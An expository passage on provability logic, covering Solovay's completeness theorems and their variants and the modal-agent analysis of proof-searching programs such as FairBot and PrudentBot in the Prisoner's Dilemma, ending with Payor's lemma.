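For every world i other than 0 and every modal formula B, the following then holds:

- if B is true at i, then PA ⊢ Sᵢ → B*
- if B is false at i, then PA ⊢ Sᵢ → ¬B*

The proof is by induction on the length of B. The claim for letters follows from the choice of p* and fact 1, and the connectives are routine. The remaining case is when B has the form □C.

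Suppose □C is true at i. Then C is true at every world that i sees, so PA proves that the sentence for each of those worlds implies C*, and hence that their disjunction implies C*. By D1 and D2, PA proves that if the disjunction is provable, so is C*. By fact 3, Sᵢ implies that the disjunction is provable, so PA ⊢ Sᵢ → □C*.

Suppose instead that □C is false at i. Then C is false at some world j that i sees, so PA ⊢ Sⱼ → ¬C*, or equivalently PA ⊢ C* → ¬Sⱼ. By D1 and D2, PA ⊢ □C* → □¬Sⱼ. Fact 2 gives PA ⊢ Sᵢ → ¬□¬Sⱼ, so PA ⊢ Sᵢ → ¬□C*.

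Since A is false at the root, PA ⊢ S₁ → ¬A*. If PA proved A*, it would also refute S₁, which fact 4 rules out. So PA does not prove A*, which completes the proof.

In the example, world 1 sees worlds 2 and 3, so S₁ implies that PA refutes neither S₂ nor S₃. Since S₂ and S₃ are incompatible, a proof of S₂ would refute S₃, so S₁ also implies that PA does not prove S₂. PA therefore proves that S₁ implies ¬(□S₂ ∨ □¬S₂). Since PA cannot refute S₁, it does not prove □S₂ ∨ □¬S₂.

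A shorter argument works for this formula. If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes G, so □G ∨ □¬G is false and PA does not prove it. This argument does not work for the earlier candidate, □(□p ∨ □¬p) → (□p ∨ □¬p), because all its realizations are true. But that candidate is false at the root of the same tree, so by Solovay's proof, PA does not prove the realization in which p* is S₂.

### Proofs without fixed points and proofs without models

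In 2009 Joseph Shipman asked on a mailing list for logicians which important theorems have essentially only one proof. Giovanni Sambin suggested Solovay's theorem. Pakhomov (2017), in *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points*, then gave a proof whose sentences do not use the diagonal lemma. One of the examples is the formula

◇v → (◇u → ◇(v ∧ u)),

which states that if two sentences are each consistent with PA, then so is their conjunction. Both of Pakhomov's sentences state that PA proves 0 = 1 and describe the smallest code x of such a proof. They use log\*(x), a function that grows extremely slowly and equals 5 for every x from 65,536 up to just below 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The sentence for v adds that log\*(x) is even, and the sentence for u adds that it is odd. Each is consistent with PA, but they contradict each other, so PA does not prove the formula for this pair.

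These sentences are more explicit than Solovay's because none of them refers to itself. But Pakhomov still relies on Gödel's second theorem and on results of Pavel Pudlák, whose proofs use the diagonal lemma.

In *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026) keep Solovay's method but replace the tree of worlds with a strategy in a game. The game is a search for a GL proof of a formula, played between a verifier and a refuter. It always ends, so exactly one player has a winning strategy. If GL does not prove the formula, that player is the refuter, whose strategy forms a finite tree. Becker and Sierra Miranda embed this tree in arithmetic much as Solovay embedded his. For GL this mainly gives another proof of the same result, but the method also works for the logic ER, which has two kinds of provability and no adequate class of possible-worlds frames.

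The theorem now has a computer-checked proof. Maggesi and Perini Brogi had verified only the modal half. On 6 April 2025, Saitou and Noguchi completed a Lean proof of the arithmetical half for PA and other theories that contain IΣ₁, without AI-generated code. Their project also covers Solovay's second theorem.

### Formulas that are true under every realization

Solovay's second theorem characterizes the modal formulas that are true under every realization, whether or not PA proves them. If PA is sound, these include every formula □A → A, although PA does not prove all of their realizations. Let GLS be the logic whose axioms are all theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A, with modus ponens as its only rule. The theorem states that, if PA is sound, a modal formula is true under every realization exactly when GLS proves it.

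GLS cannot include necessitation, which leads to a contradiction when combined with □A → A and Löb's axiom.

GLS reduces to GL. Suppose □B₁, …, □Bₘ are the boxed subformulas of A. Then GLS proves A exactly when GL proves

(□B₁ → B₁) ∧ … ∧ (□Bₘ → Bₘ) → A,

so a program can decide GLS too.

The proof uses the same function as before. Suppose GL does not prove this implication. Then some finite tree has a root 1 where A is false and every □Bₖ → Bₖ is true. Add world 0 as before, and give each letter the same truth value there as at 1. Every subformula of A then has the same truth value at 0 as at 1. World 0 sees 1 and everything that 1 sees. If □Bₖ is true at 1, then so is Bₖ, and therefore □Bₖ is true at 0. If □Bₖ is false at 1, it is also false at 0. If we include S₀ in p* whenever p is true at 0, we can therefore extend the induction to world 0 for these subformulas, which gives PA ⊢ S₀ →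 ¬A*. Since S₀ is true, A* is false.

Solovay's theorem for GLS concerns which sentences are true, and so what a program actually does. His theorem for GL concerns what PA proves about that action, which is all that another program searching for PA proofs can respond to. For example, FairBot's defection against DefectBot is equivalent to ¬□⊥. GLS proves this formula and GL does not, so FairBot defects but PA does not prove that it does.

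A theory that extends PA with other true arithmetic sentences may prove some of these extra formulas. PA+n proves A* exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → A*. By Solovay's first theorem, PA+n therefore proves A under every realization exactly when GL proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → A. PA can prove even more if □ stands for provability in a much weaker theory. According to Japaridze and de Jongh, PA proves every theorem of GLS when that theory is IΣ₁. In particular, for each arithmetic sentence S, PA proves that if IΣ₁ proves S, then S.

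### Some unprovable sentence, not every sentence

By Solovay's first theorem, if GL does not prove a formula, then PA fails to prove at least one of its realizations. PA may still prove the particular realization we care about. For example, GL does not prove □p → p, but PA proves every realization in which p stands for a theorem of PA. So if an analysis of an agent leads to a formula that GL does not prove, and one of its letters stands for a particular opponent's action, we still have to examine that opponent to determine whether PA proves the realization.

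In a stronger, uniform version of the theorem, a single realization turns every modal formula that GL does not prove into a sentence that PA does not prove. According to Japaridze and de Jongh, several logicians proved this version between 1979 and 1984. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) states that there is a realization * such that, for every modal formula A, if PA proves A*, then GL proves A. The sentences this realization assigns to the letters have no provable relations to one another beyond those that hold for all sentences. As of September 2026, Saitou and Noguchi's Lean proof of the uniform version was still incomplete.

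Most sentences have further relations. Each sentence has its own set of modal formulas that PA proves about it. For G, this set includes p ↔ ¬□p. V. Yu. Shavrukov determined in 1993 which sets can arise in this way. Suppose a program can list the set, and it contains all theorems of GL and is closed under modus ponens and necessitation. Then it is the set for some choice of sentences exactly if it is consistent and meets two conditions:

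- if □A is in the set, so is A
- if □A ∨ □B is in the set, so is □A or □B

### Which theories have this logic

Solovay's first theorem also holds for theories other than PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives sufficient conditions from a 1991 paper by de Jongh, Marc Jumelet and Franco Montagna. The theory needs a sufficiently simple list of axioms, and it must contain IΔ₀+EXP, which allows induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers but proves that 2ˣ always exists. It also must not prove any false sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory meets these conditions if it proves no such false sentence. An agent that searched for proofs in set theory instead of PA could prove more sentences, but the general laws of provability would stay the same. Japaridze and de Jongh consider this a drawback in one respect, because the logic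 cannot distinguish between most interesting properties of theories.

Nobody knows how far below IΔ₀+EXP the theorem extends. GL is sound for IΔ₀+Ω₁, which replaces 2ˣ with the slower-growing function x^log(x), but it may not be complete. The difficulty comes from fact 3, whose proof assumes that if h reaches a world, the theory proves that it does. Rineke Verbrugge showed that weak theories lack a general principle of this kind if a plausible conjecture in complexity theory holds. In 1993 she and Alessandro Berarducci were able to embed only certain trees. In July 2026, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still listed the question as open, with an answer that may depend on unsolved problems in complexity theory.

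A theory's provability logic also depends on whether the theory uses classical logic. Heyting Arithmetic has the same axioms as PA but uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) points out that the provability logic of Heyting Arithmetic contains principles that PA's lacks. One example is □(A ∨ B) → □(A ∨ □B), which Daniel Leivant discovered.

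For unsound theories, the answer depends on how close the theory comes to proving a contradiction. Let □ stand for provability in T, a theory that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list. Albert Visser showed in 1981 that T proves exactly the laws of GL unless T proves □ⁿ⊥ for some n. Lev Beklemishev determined in 1989 which laws are true of T. The table gives both results.

| Theory T | Laws that T proves | Laws that are true of T |
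|---|---|---|
| T is sound | GL | GLS |
| T is unsound but proves no false sentence of the form "some number passes this check" | GL | GL with ¬□⊥ and □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B) |
| T proves such a false sentence but does not prove □ⁿ⊥ for any n | GL | GL with ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every n |
| T proves □ⁿ⊥, and n is the smallest such number | GL with □ⁿ⊥ | GL with □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ and ¬□ⁿ⊥ |

PA with the added false axiom □⊥ belongs in the last row, with n = 1. This theory proves □A for every sentence A, so it proves that a FairBot searching for proofs in it cooperates with every opponent, including DefectBot. Saitou and Noguchi verified both columns in Lean.

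### Adding quantifiers

GL has no quantifiers, so it cannot express a claim about all numbers, such as a claim about all proof lengths. Even simple principles that combine quantifiers with □ can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example

∀x □A(x) → □∀x A(x),

where A(x) states that x does not code a proof of ⊥. If PA is consistent, it proves A(x) for each particular number x, but it does not prove the general statement, which expresses its own consistency.

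In 1986 Valery Vardanyan showed that no program can list the quantified modal formulas that PA proves under all realizations, so no axiom system can capture them. Visser and Maartje de Jonge extended the result to a wide range of other theories in 2006. Some restricted languages avoid the problem. For example, Ana de Almeida Borges and Joost Joosten found a complete and decidable system for formulas built only with "and", ◇ and "for all".

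### Letterless formulas do not need Solovay's construction

For a letterless formula, we can prove completeness without the function h. Suppose GL does not prove a letterless formula A. Then A is false at some level n of the ladder of worlds in which each world sees all the lower ones. Since □ⁿ⊥ is true exactly at the levels below n, the implication □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ is false only at level n, where A is false too. So the formula

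A → (□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥)

is true at every level, and GL proves it. By arithmetical soundness, PA proves it as well.

Suppose PA proved A. Then it would prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, which is □(□ⁿ⊥) → □ⁿ⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove □ⁿ⊥. But if PA is sound, □ⁿ⊥ is false, so PA does not prove A.

One example is the formula ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥, which PA proves exactly if PA+1 proves its own consistency. The formula is true at level 0 and false at level 1. If PA proved it, PA would also prove the contrapositive, □□⊥ → □⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent.

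The ladder also determines whether a letterless sentence A is true. The value of A stops changing at some level n. If A is true from level n onward, GL proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → A, and so does PA. If PA is sound, ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true, so A is true. If A is false from level n onward, the same argument applied to ¬A shows that A is false. In a 1975 list of 102 open problems, Harvey Friedman asked whether a program can decide which letterless sentences are true. Boolos announced that year that one can, and Solovay cites both.

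A modal agent's action depends only on a modal formula about what can be proved about its opponent's actions. A game between two modal agents therefore gives equations whose letters all occur inside boxes, and the solutions are letterless. An agent's solution is true at every level exactly if PA proves that the agent cooperates. If PA is sound, the solution is true from some level onward exactly if the agent does cooperate. These conclusions depend on the fixed point theorem, modal completeness, arithmetical soundness and Löb's theorem, but not on Solovay's construction.

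His construction does matter for laws about arbitrary programs. Consider the formula

□((p ∧ □p) → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p).

PA proves it whenever p and q are letterless. The left half is false at a level of the ladder only if there is a lower level m where q is false, with p true at m and every level below it. Similarly, the right half is false only if there is a lower level k where p is false, with q true at k and every level below it. If both halves were false at the same level, k would have to be above m, because p is false at k but true at m and below. By the same reasoning, m would have to be above k, so the two halves cannot both be false.

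On the tree with two end worlds, however, the formula is false at the root if p is true only at world 2 and q only at world 3. By Solovay's proof, PA does not prove the formula when p is S₂ and q is S₃. A program can cooperate exactly when S₂ is true by searching for proofs of ¬S₂ and ¬S₃ and cooperating only if it finds a proof of ¬S₂ first. Another program can do the same with S₂ and S₃ swapped. So PA can prove this law for the actions of every pair of modal agents that play each other, but not for every pair of programs.

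## Working out what proof-searching agents do in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest program that cooperates in this game without risk is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. R. Preston McAfee proposed it in 1984, and J. V. Howard did so independently in 1988. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

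LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his CliqueBot in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the language of recursion theory. The two original CliqueBots would therefore defect against each other. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but Barasz and colleagues object that the designer then has to do all the reasoning about opponents in advance. Programs that simulate their opponents are more flexible, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) shows that without a shared source of randomness they cannot reach all the outcomes that Tennenholtz showed to be possible for programs in general.

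### FairBot and two proofs that it cooperates

FairBot cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Writing [X(Y)] as short for [X(Y) = C], and FB for FairBot, this is

PA ⊢ [FB(X)] ↔ □[X(FB)].

When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, X is FB, so the equation becomes [FB(FB)] ↔ □[FB(FB)]. PA proves the right-to-left direction, □[FB(FB)] → [FB(FB)], so by Löb's theorem it also proves [FB(FB)].

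This proof depends on the two sentences being the same, which they are not if two people write FairBot separately. Call the two versions FB₁ and FB₂, let A be [FB₁(FB₂)], and let B be [FB₂(FB₁)]. PA then proves each of the following lines:

1. □B → A and □A → B, from the two programs' definitions.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), by D1 and D2.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from 2 and 3.
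5. A ∧ B, from 4 by Löb's theorem.

The proof never compares the programs' code, so it doesn't matter if one version has comments or is in another language.

A similar argument for mutual defection fails because FairBot defects when no proof exists, and PA cannot prove that none exists. If PA proved that FB₁ defects, it would prove ¬□B. Because an inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including B, PA would then be proving its own consistency.

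The two programs can cooperate even when they search for proofs in different theories. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, FB₁ uses PA with the false axiom □⊥, and FB₂ uses PA+1. These theories contradict each other, but both contain PA, and PA can verify this. If PA proves A ∧ B, both programs find the proofs they need, so line 4 still holds and they cooperate. Some other opponents can still exploit FB₁.

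Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. Each earns 2, and a replacement program could earn 3 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which cannot happen if PA is sound. *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, a draft by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, makes this argument for programs that meet two conditions. They never cooperate with a defector, and a theory can prove that they respond to certain proofs by cooperating.

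Slepnev had introduced the idea in 2010 in *AI cooperation in practice*, a puzzle on the forum LessWrong. Each of two programs searches for a proof that both return the same value, and cooperates if it finds one. Slepnev wrote out the solution on the forum's wiki under the username Cousin it. The solution follows the proof of Löb's theorem in twelve steps, with a length limit on each proof, and works even if the two programs use different proof systems.

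Without the length limits, this program is a version of FairBot. If p stands for its own cooperation and q for its opponent's, the program's rule is p ↔ □(p ↔ q). Replacing p with ⊤ inside the box, as the fixed point rule allows, gives □(⊤ ↔ q), which simplifies to □q.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and earns 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real fault. They argue that many things behave like CooperateBot but aren't agents anyone would want to reward. In their deliberately silly example, a person with a cold could go out and infect friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. Caring about the other player's welfare changes the payoffs, and the game may then no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

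Patrick LaVictoire had been looking for a better agent before the paper's authors met. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) recounts that in August 2012 Slepnev found a fatal flaw in LaVictoire's agent Masquerade, caused by Löb's theorem. LaVictoire repaired it the following month by having it move between different formal systems, but in October he noticed that it failed his own test of optimality. The joint paper came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Its main new agent, PrudentBot, cooperates with X exactly if both of these conditions hold:

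- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 proves a sentence exactly if PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies it. With PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, the definition is therefore

PA ⊢ [PB(X)] ↔ □[X(PB)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB)]).

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot condition because it cooperates with everyone. FairBot passes it, because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

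### The four agents, level by level

We can now work out every match level by level, where a boxed formula is true at a level if its contents are true at all lower levels. We start with the matches against DefectBot because PrudentBot's formula refers to them. Both [FB(DB)] and [PB(DB)] are equivalent to □⊥. In the table, CB stands for CooperateBot, and C and D show the row agent's action at each level.

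| Match | Condition for cooperating | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 onward | Settles at level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB against any agent | ⊤ | C | C | C | 0 |
| DB against any agent | ⊥ | D | D | D | 0 |
| FB against CB | □⊤ | C | C | C | 0 |
| FB against DB | □⊥ | C | D | D | 1 |
| FB against FB | □[FB(FB)] | C | C | C | 0 |
| FB against PB | □[PB(FB)] | C | C | C | 0 |
| PB against CB | □⊤ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ⊥) | C | C | D | 2 |
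| PB against DB | □⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ⊤) | C | D | D | 1 |
| PB against FB | □[FB(PB)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥) | C | C | C | 0 |
| PB against PB | □[PB(PB)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥) | C | C | C | 0 |

If an action settles at level n, then PA+n proves that the agent takes it. If every PA+n is consistent, the agent really does take the settled action. PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot settles at level 2 because its condition for cooperating simplifies to □□⊥, which means that PA+1 is inconsistent.

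Suppose each agent plays one match against each of the four, including a copy of itself. With the payoffs given at the start, PrudentBot earns 8 in total, FairBot 7, DefectBot 6 and CooperateBot 4. PrudentBot is ahead of FairBot only because it defects against CooperateBot.

### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

Suppose we change the DefectBot condition so that it requires a proof in PA. Call the new agent V:

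[V(X)] ↔ □[X(V)] ∧ □¬[X(DB)].

V's action against DefectBot is still □⊥. When V plays its own copy, the equation for p = [V(V)] is therefore

p ↔ □p ∧ □¬□⊥.

At level 0 both boxed formulas are true, so p is true. But ¬□⊥ is false at level 0, which is accessible from every higher level, so p is false from level 1 onward and both copies defect. To cooperate, V would need a PA proof that V defects against DefectBot, and such a proof would show PA's consistency.

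V also fails against FairBot, for a more general reason. FairBot, PrudentBot and V all decide using only boxed formulas, and every boxed formula is true at level 0, so any such agent makes the same move at level 0 against every opponent. V cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with V and defects against DefectBot, which would require X to make different moves against them at level 0. If PA is consistent, V therefore defects against every agent of this type and does no better than DefectBot. With PA+1, the condition contains ¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB)], which is automatically true at level 0, so X's move against DefectBot at that level no longer matters.

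Barasz and colleagues add that a theory higher than PA+1 would let PrudentBot cooperate with more agents at no cost in safety. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* supplies an agent that shows the difference. It cooperates exactly if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates:

[W(X)] ↔ □□[X(W)].

W cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem, and no defector can exploit it if PA is sound. W cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □□⊥ holds, so proving that W defects against DefectBot means proving that PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot defects against W, and W then defects too. If PrudentBot used PA+2 to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot, the two would cooperate.

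FairBot cooperates with W and earns 2, while PrudentBot earns 1 against it. Arbital's *Modal combat* states that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, but W is a counterexample if domination means doing at least as well against every opponent.

### What holds for every modal agent

Barasz and colleagues generalize these definitions to what they call modal agents. A modal agent of rank 0 has a formula φ(p) in which p occurs only inside boxes, and for every opponent Z,

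PA ⊢ [X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)]).

A modal agent of higher rank can also depend on how the opponent acts against a fixed list of lower-ranked modal agents. FairBot has rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula mentions DefectBot. The ranks prevent circular definitions in which agent X depends on how opponents treat agent Y and Y depends on how they treat X.

The formula may also mention the agent's own action inside boxes. The fixed point theorem then gives an equivalent formula that doesn't mention that action. For example, Slepnev's rule p ↔ □(p ↔ q) reduces to p ↔ □q.

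**When two modal agents play, the result depends only on their formulas, not on the rest of their source code.** If we substitute Y's formula into X's, we get an equation in which [X(Y)] depends on itself, always inside boxes, and on matches with lower-rank agents. Once we solve those matches, the equation has a letterless solution, which PA proves equivalent to [X(Y)].

**Modal agents respond only to behavior.** Two agents Y and Z are behaviorally equivalent if, for every agent V, PA proves that Y and Z take the same action against V. A modal agent X then provably takes the same action against Y and Z, because replacing a sentence inside a box with a provably equivalent one does not change whether the boxed formula is true. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, since it cooperates with exact copies of itself but not with a rewritten program that provably behaves the same way.

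A proof-searching agent can treat Y and Z differently even if they in fact always take the same action. For example, let Y be DefectBot, and let Z cooperate exactly if PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, Z always defects, just as DefectBot does. But UnfairBot, which cooperates exactly if PA proves that the opponent defects against it, cooperates with DefectBot and defects against Z, because PA cannot prove that Z defects.

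**An agent that consults no third party cannot cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot.** Let X be such an agent, with rank 0 and formula φ, and suppose FairBot cooperates with X, so that PA ⊢ [X(FB)].

1. By D1, PA ⊢ □[X(FB)]. This boxed sentence is FairBot's condition for cooperating, so PA also proves [FB(X)].
2. PA therefore proves that [FB(X)] is equivalent to ⊤, and hence that φ([FB(X)]) is equivalent to φ(⊤).
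3. φ([FB(X)]) is equivalent to [X(FB)], and φ(⊤) is equivalent to [X(CB)].
4. So PA ⊢ [X(CB)], and X cooperates with CooperateBot.

X's action depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's action against X. PA proves that FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with X, so X acts the same way against both. PrudentBot can distinguish them because it also checks how they act against DefectBot.

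The theorem does not stop a rank-0 agent from cooperating with itself while defecting against CooperateBot. For example, an agent could cooperate exactly if PA+1, but not PA, proves that the opponent cooperates. Against its own copy, the equation is

p ↔ ¬□p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → p).

This makes p false at level 0 and true from level 1 onward, so the two copies cooperate. The agent defects against CooperateBot because PA already proves that CooperateBot cooperates. The theorem rules out cooperation with FairBot, and both agents defect in that match.

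### Why there is no best modal agent

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X we can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues asked whether "best" could be usefully defined if the competition were restricted to modal agents, which cannot recognize a particular program by its code. They found three obstacles.

Modal agents can reward or punish one another for how they treat a third agent. TrollBot cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. It also defects against itself, because it cooperates with DefectBot exactly if □⊥ holds, and so cooperates with its own copy exactly if □□⊥ holds, which is false if PA is sound.

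The same construction works for any two modal agents X and Y that act differently against some modal agent Z. Let n be large enough that both actions have settled by level n. If X cooperates with Z and Y defects, the new agent cooperates with an opponent exactly if PA+n proves that the opponent cooperates with Z. If Y cooperates with Z and X defects, the new agent cooperates exactly if PA+n proves that the opponent defects against Z. In both cases it cooperates with X and defects against Y.

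JustBot illustrates a different obstacle. It cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, whose code JustBot contains. An algorithm that cooperates only with that exact FairBot program earns 3 against JustBot and leaves it with 0. But JustBot and FairBot have the same condition for cooperating, so they are behaviorally equivalent and every modal agent treats them alike. A modal agent that defects against JustBot therefore also defects against FairBot, so both defect against it and it cannot earn the 3.

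The last obstacle comes from opponents that take a long time to show what they will do. For each number K, there is an agent WaitFairBot with the formula

[WFB(X)] ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(WFB)]).

Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues omitted their proof because of its length, but there is a short one using the levels. Suppose the agent X defects against DefectBot from level n onward, and let K be at least n.

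1. ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ is false at levels 0 to K, so WaitFairBot defects against every agent at those levels, just as DefectBot does.
2. X's action at level K depends only on what its opponent does at lower levels. It is therefore the same against WaitFairBot as against DefectBot, which is D.
3. At level K, ¬□ᴷ⊥ is true and [X(WFB)] is false, so the implication inside WaitFairBot's box is false there. Every level above K sees level K, so the box is false at all of them.
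4. WaitFairBot therefore defects at every level.

CooperateBot does achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot for every K, but it also cooperates with DefectBot.

Similarly, no modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate with it. PA would have to prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot and defects against UnfairBot, but at level 0 the agent makes the same move against both.

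Barasz and colleagues still thought PrudentBot was good enough against the opponents it was likely to meet, because nobody trying to win the game would write TrollBot or JustBot. They did not find a way to make this argument precise. They also left open whether agents that can quantify over opponents would avoid the obstacles. For example, such an agent might cooperate only after proving that its opponent never cooperates with a defector. A commenter on Arbital's page later concluded that the evidence was against any deeply useful notion of optimality for modal agents.

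### Other games

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition to games with any finite number of players and actions, using one formula for each action. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the choices match, while player 2 wins if they differ. The ordinary game has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random with equal probabilities. If the players instead submit modal agents, there is no equilibrium, even if they pick their agents at random.

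The proof shows that either player can win with probability as close to 1 as desired against any fixed strategy of the other:

1. A boxed formula changes value at most once as the level rises, so a modal agent's move changes only finitely many times, whatever its opponent does.
2. Consider a rule called PerseveranceBot, which at each level makes the move that would have won against its opponent's move one level below. Once a modal agent's move stops changing, PerseveranceBot wins.
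3. PerseveranceBot is not itself a modal agent, because against some opponents its move could keep changing forever. But against any finite set of modal agents, all moves have settled by some level N. A modal agent can copy PerseveranceBot up to that point and then stop changing its move, and so beat them all.
4. There are only countably many modal agents, so for any random choice among them, some finite set contains the chosen agent with probability greater than 1 − ε.

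In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible. According to the post, no equilibrium exists because each modal agent's own move is deterministic. If agents can also randomize their moves, then every finite game with algebraic payoffs has an equilibrium, because each player can submit an agent that plays an ordinary equilibrium strategy and ignores its opponents.

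Modal agents can also use their moves at low levels as signals. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots still form an equilibrium with 2 each, but the players would do better if they took turns earning 10. If both randomize independently between C and D, the most each can expect is 23/7, or about 3.29. With modal agents, each can expect 5. Player 1 picks an agent at random, and player 2's agent uses that agent's moves at low levels, which do not affect its final move, to determine who should defect. This can be an equilibrium, but only if the players choose among agents of unlimited rank. If rank is limited, no equilibrium gives either player more than 2.

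A commenter on the post described modal combat as "increasingly deprecated" in favor of logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise those probabilities over time.

### Which theorems these results use

The proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other uses Löb's theorem but doesn't require PA to be sound. The argument produces a PA proof that each cooperates, and a FairBot that finds this proof cooperates whether or not other PA theorems are true. Soundness matters when an agent is supposed to defect. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that every opponent cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot.

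Barasz and colleagues assume that PA is sound when they show that FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable. How much of this assumption we need depends on the opponents:

- **Programs that always halt.** Suppose such a program defects against FairBot. PA proves that it defects, by tracing the computation. If FairBot cooperated, PA would also prove that the program cooperates. The consistency of PA rules this out.
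- **Modal agents.** The opponent's action is equivalent to a letterless sentence. If every PA+n is consistent, PA proves such a sentence only if it is true at every level, and it is then true. So FairBot is safe if every PA+n is consistent.
- **Arbitrary formulas of arithmetic.** Here we need soundness in full. If PA proved any false sentence S, an opponent that cooperates exactly if S is true would always defect, while FairBot would cooperate with it.

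The table lists what the other proofs use.

| Result | What the proof uses |
|---|---|
| Two FairBots cooperate | Löb's theorem |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | consistency of PA |
| PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot | Löb's theorem |
| PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot | consistency of PA+1 |
| Modal agents' actions depend only on their formulas | existence and uniqueness of fixed points, arithmetical soundness |
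| Modal agents respond only to behavior | D1 and D2 |
| Rank-0 agents cannot tell FairBot from CooperateBot | D1 and D2 |

Barasz and colleagues cite Per Lindström's introduction to provability logic for the general theorems they use, which are arithmetical soundness and the two fixed point results. They never cite arithmetical completeness, and matches between modal agents do not require Solovay's construction because the solutions to these matches are letterless. Versions of these agents with limited proof searches need a bounded form of Löb's theorem, such as the one Critch proved.

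Completeness could matter for claims about an unspecified opponent X. Let p stand for [X(FB)] and q for [X(DB)], and suppose we conjecture that PA proves a certain modal formula in p and q for every X. If GL proves the formula, the conjecture is true by arithmetical soundness. If GL does not, then by Solovay's first theorem there are two sentences for which PA does not prove it. We can then refute the conjecture with an opponent that cooperates with FairBot exactly if the first sentence is true and with DefectBot exactly if the second is.

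Many conjectures have simpler counterexamples. For example, the conjecture that PA proves, for every X, that X does not exploit FairBot corresponds to the formula □p → p. DefectBot refutes it, because p is then ⊥ and the formula becomes ¬□⊥, which PA cannot prove. More generally, if a formula fails at some level of the ladder for some choice of truth values, we can find letterless sentences with those values up to that level and build the opponent from them. We need Solovay's construction only for formulas that hold on the ladder under every choice of truth values but fail on a branching tree. One example is the law mentioned earlier, which PA proves for every pair of modal agents but not for every pair of programs. No theorem about modal agents in the 2014 paper is of this kind.

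*A primer on provability logic* uses completeness as a shortcut. PA proves A whenever it proves □A → A, and the primer uses soundness and completeness to conclude that GL has the same rule, so that readers don't have to remember GL's axioms. The rule also follows directly in GL, by the same steps that derive Löb's theorem from its formalized version. Arbital cites Solovay's theorem to justify reading □ as "provable in PA", but arithmetical soundness is enough to justify using GL's theorems about agents as theorems of PA.

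## Getting cooperation from weaker rules and from limited proof search

The proof that two FairBots cooperate uses Löb's theorem, and it assumes that each program can search through proofs of every length. James Payor found a lemma that proves cooperation from two simple rules about provability, without Löb's theorem. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches with a length limit.

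### Payor's lemma

Payor's lemma states that if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x. Critch published it in February 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. A month later, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* put each line of the proof into words. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Critch calls the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that the group cooperates if it verifies that it will.

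| Line | Sentence | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | from 1 by necessitation and distribution | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | hypothesis | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. |
| 4 | □x → x | from 2 and 3 | It is trustworthy. |
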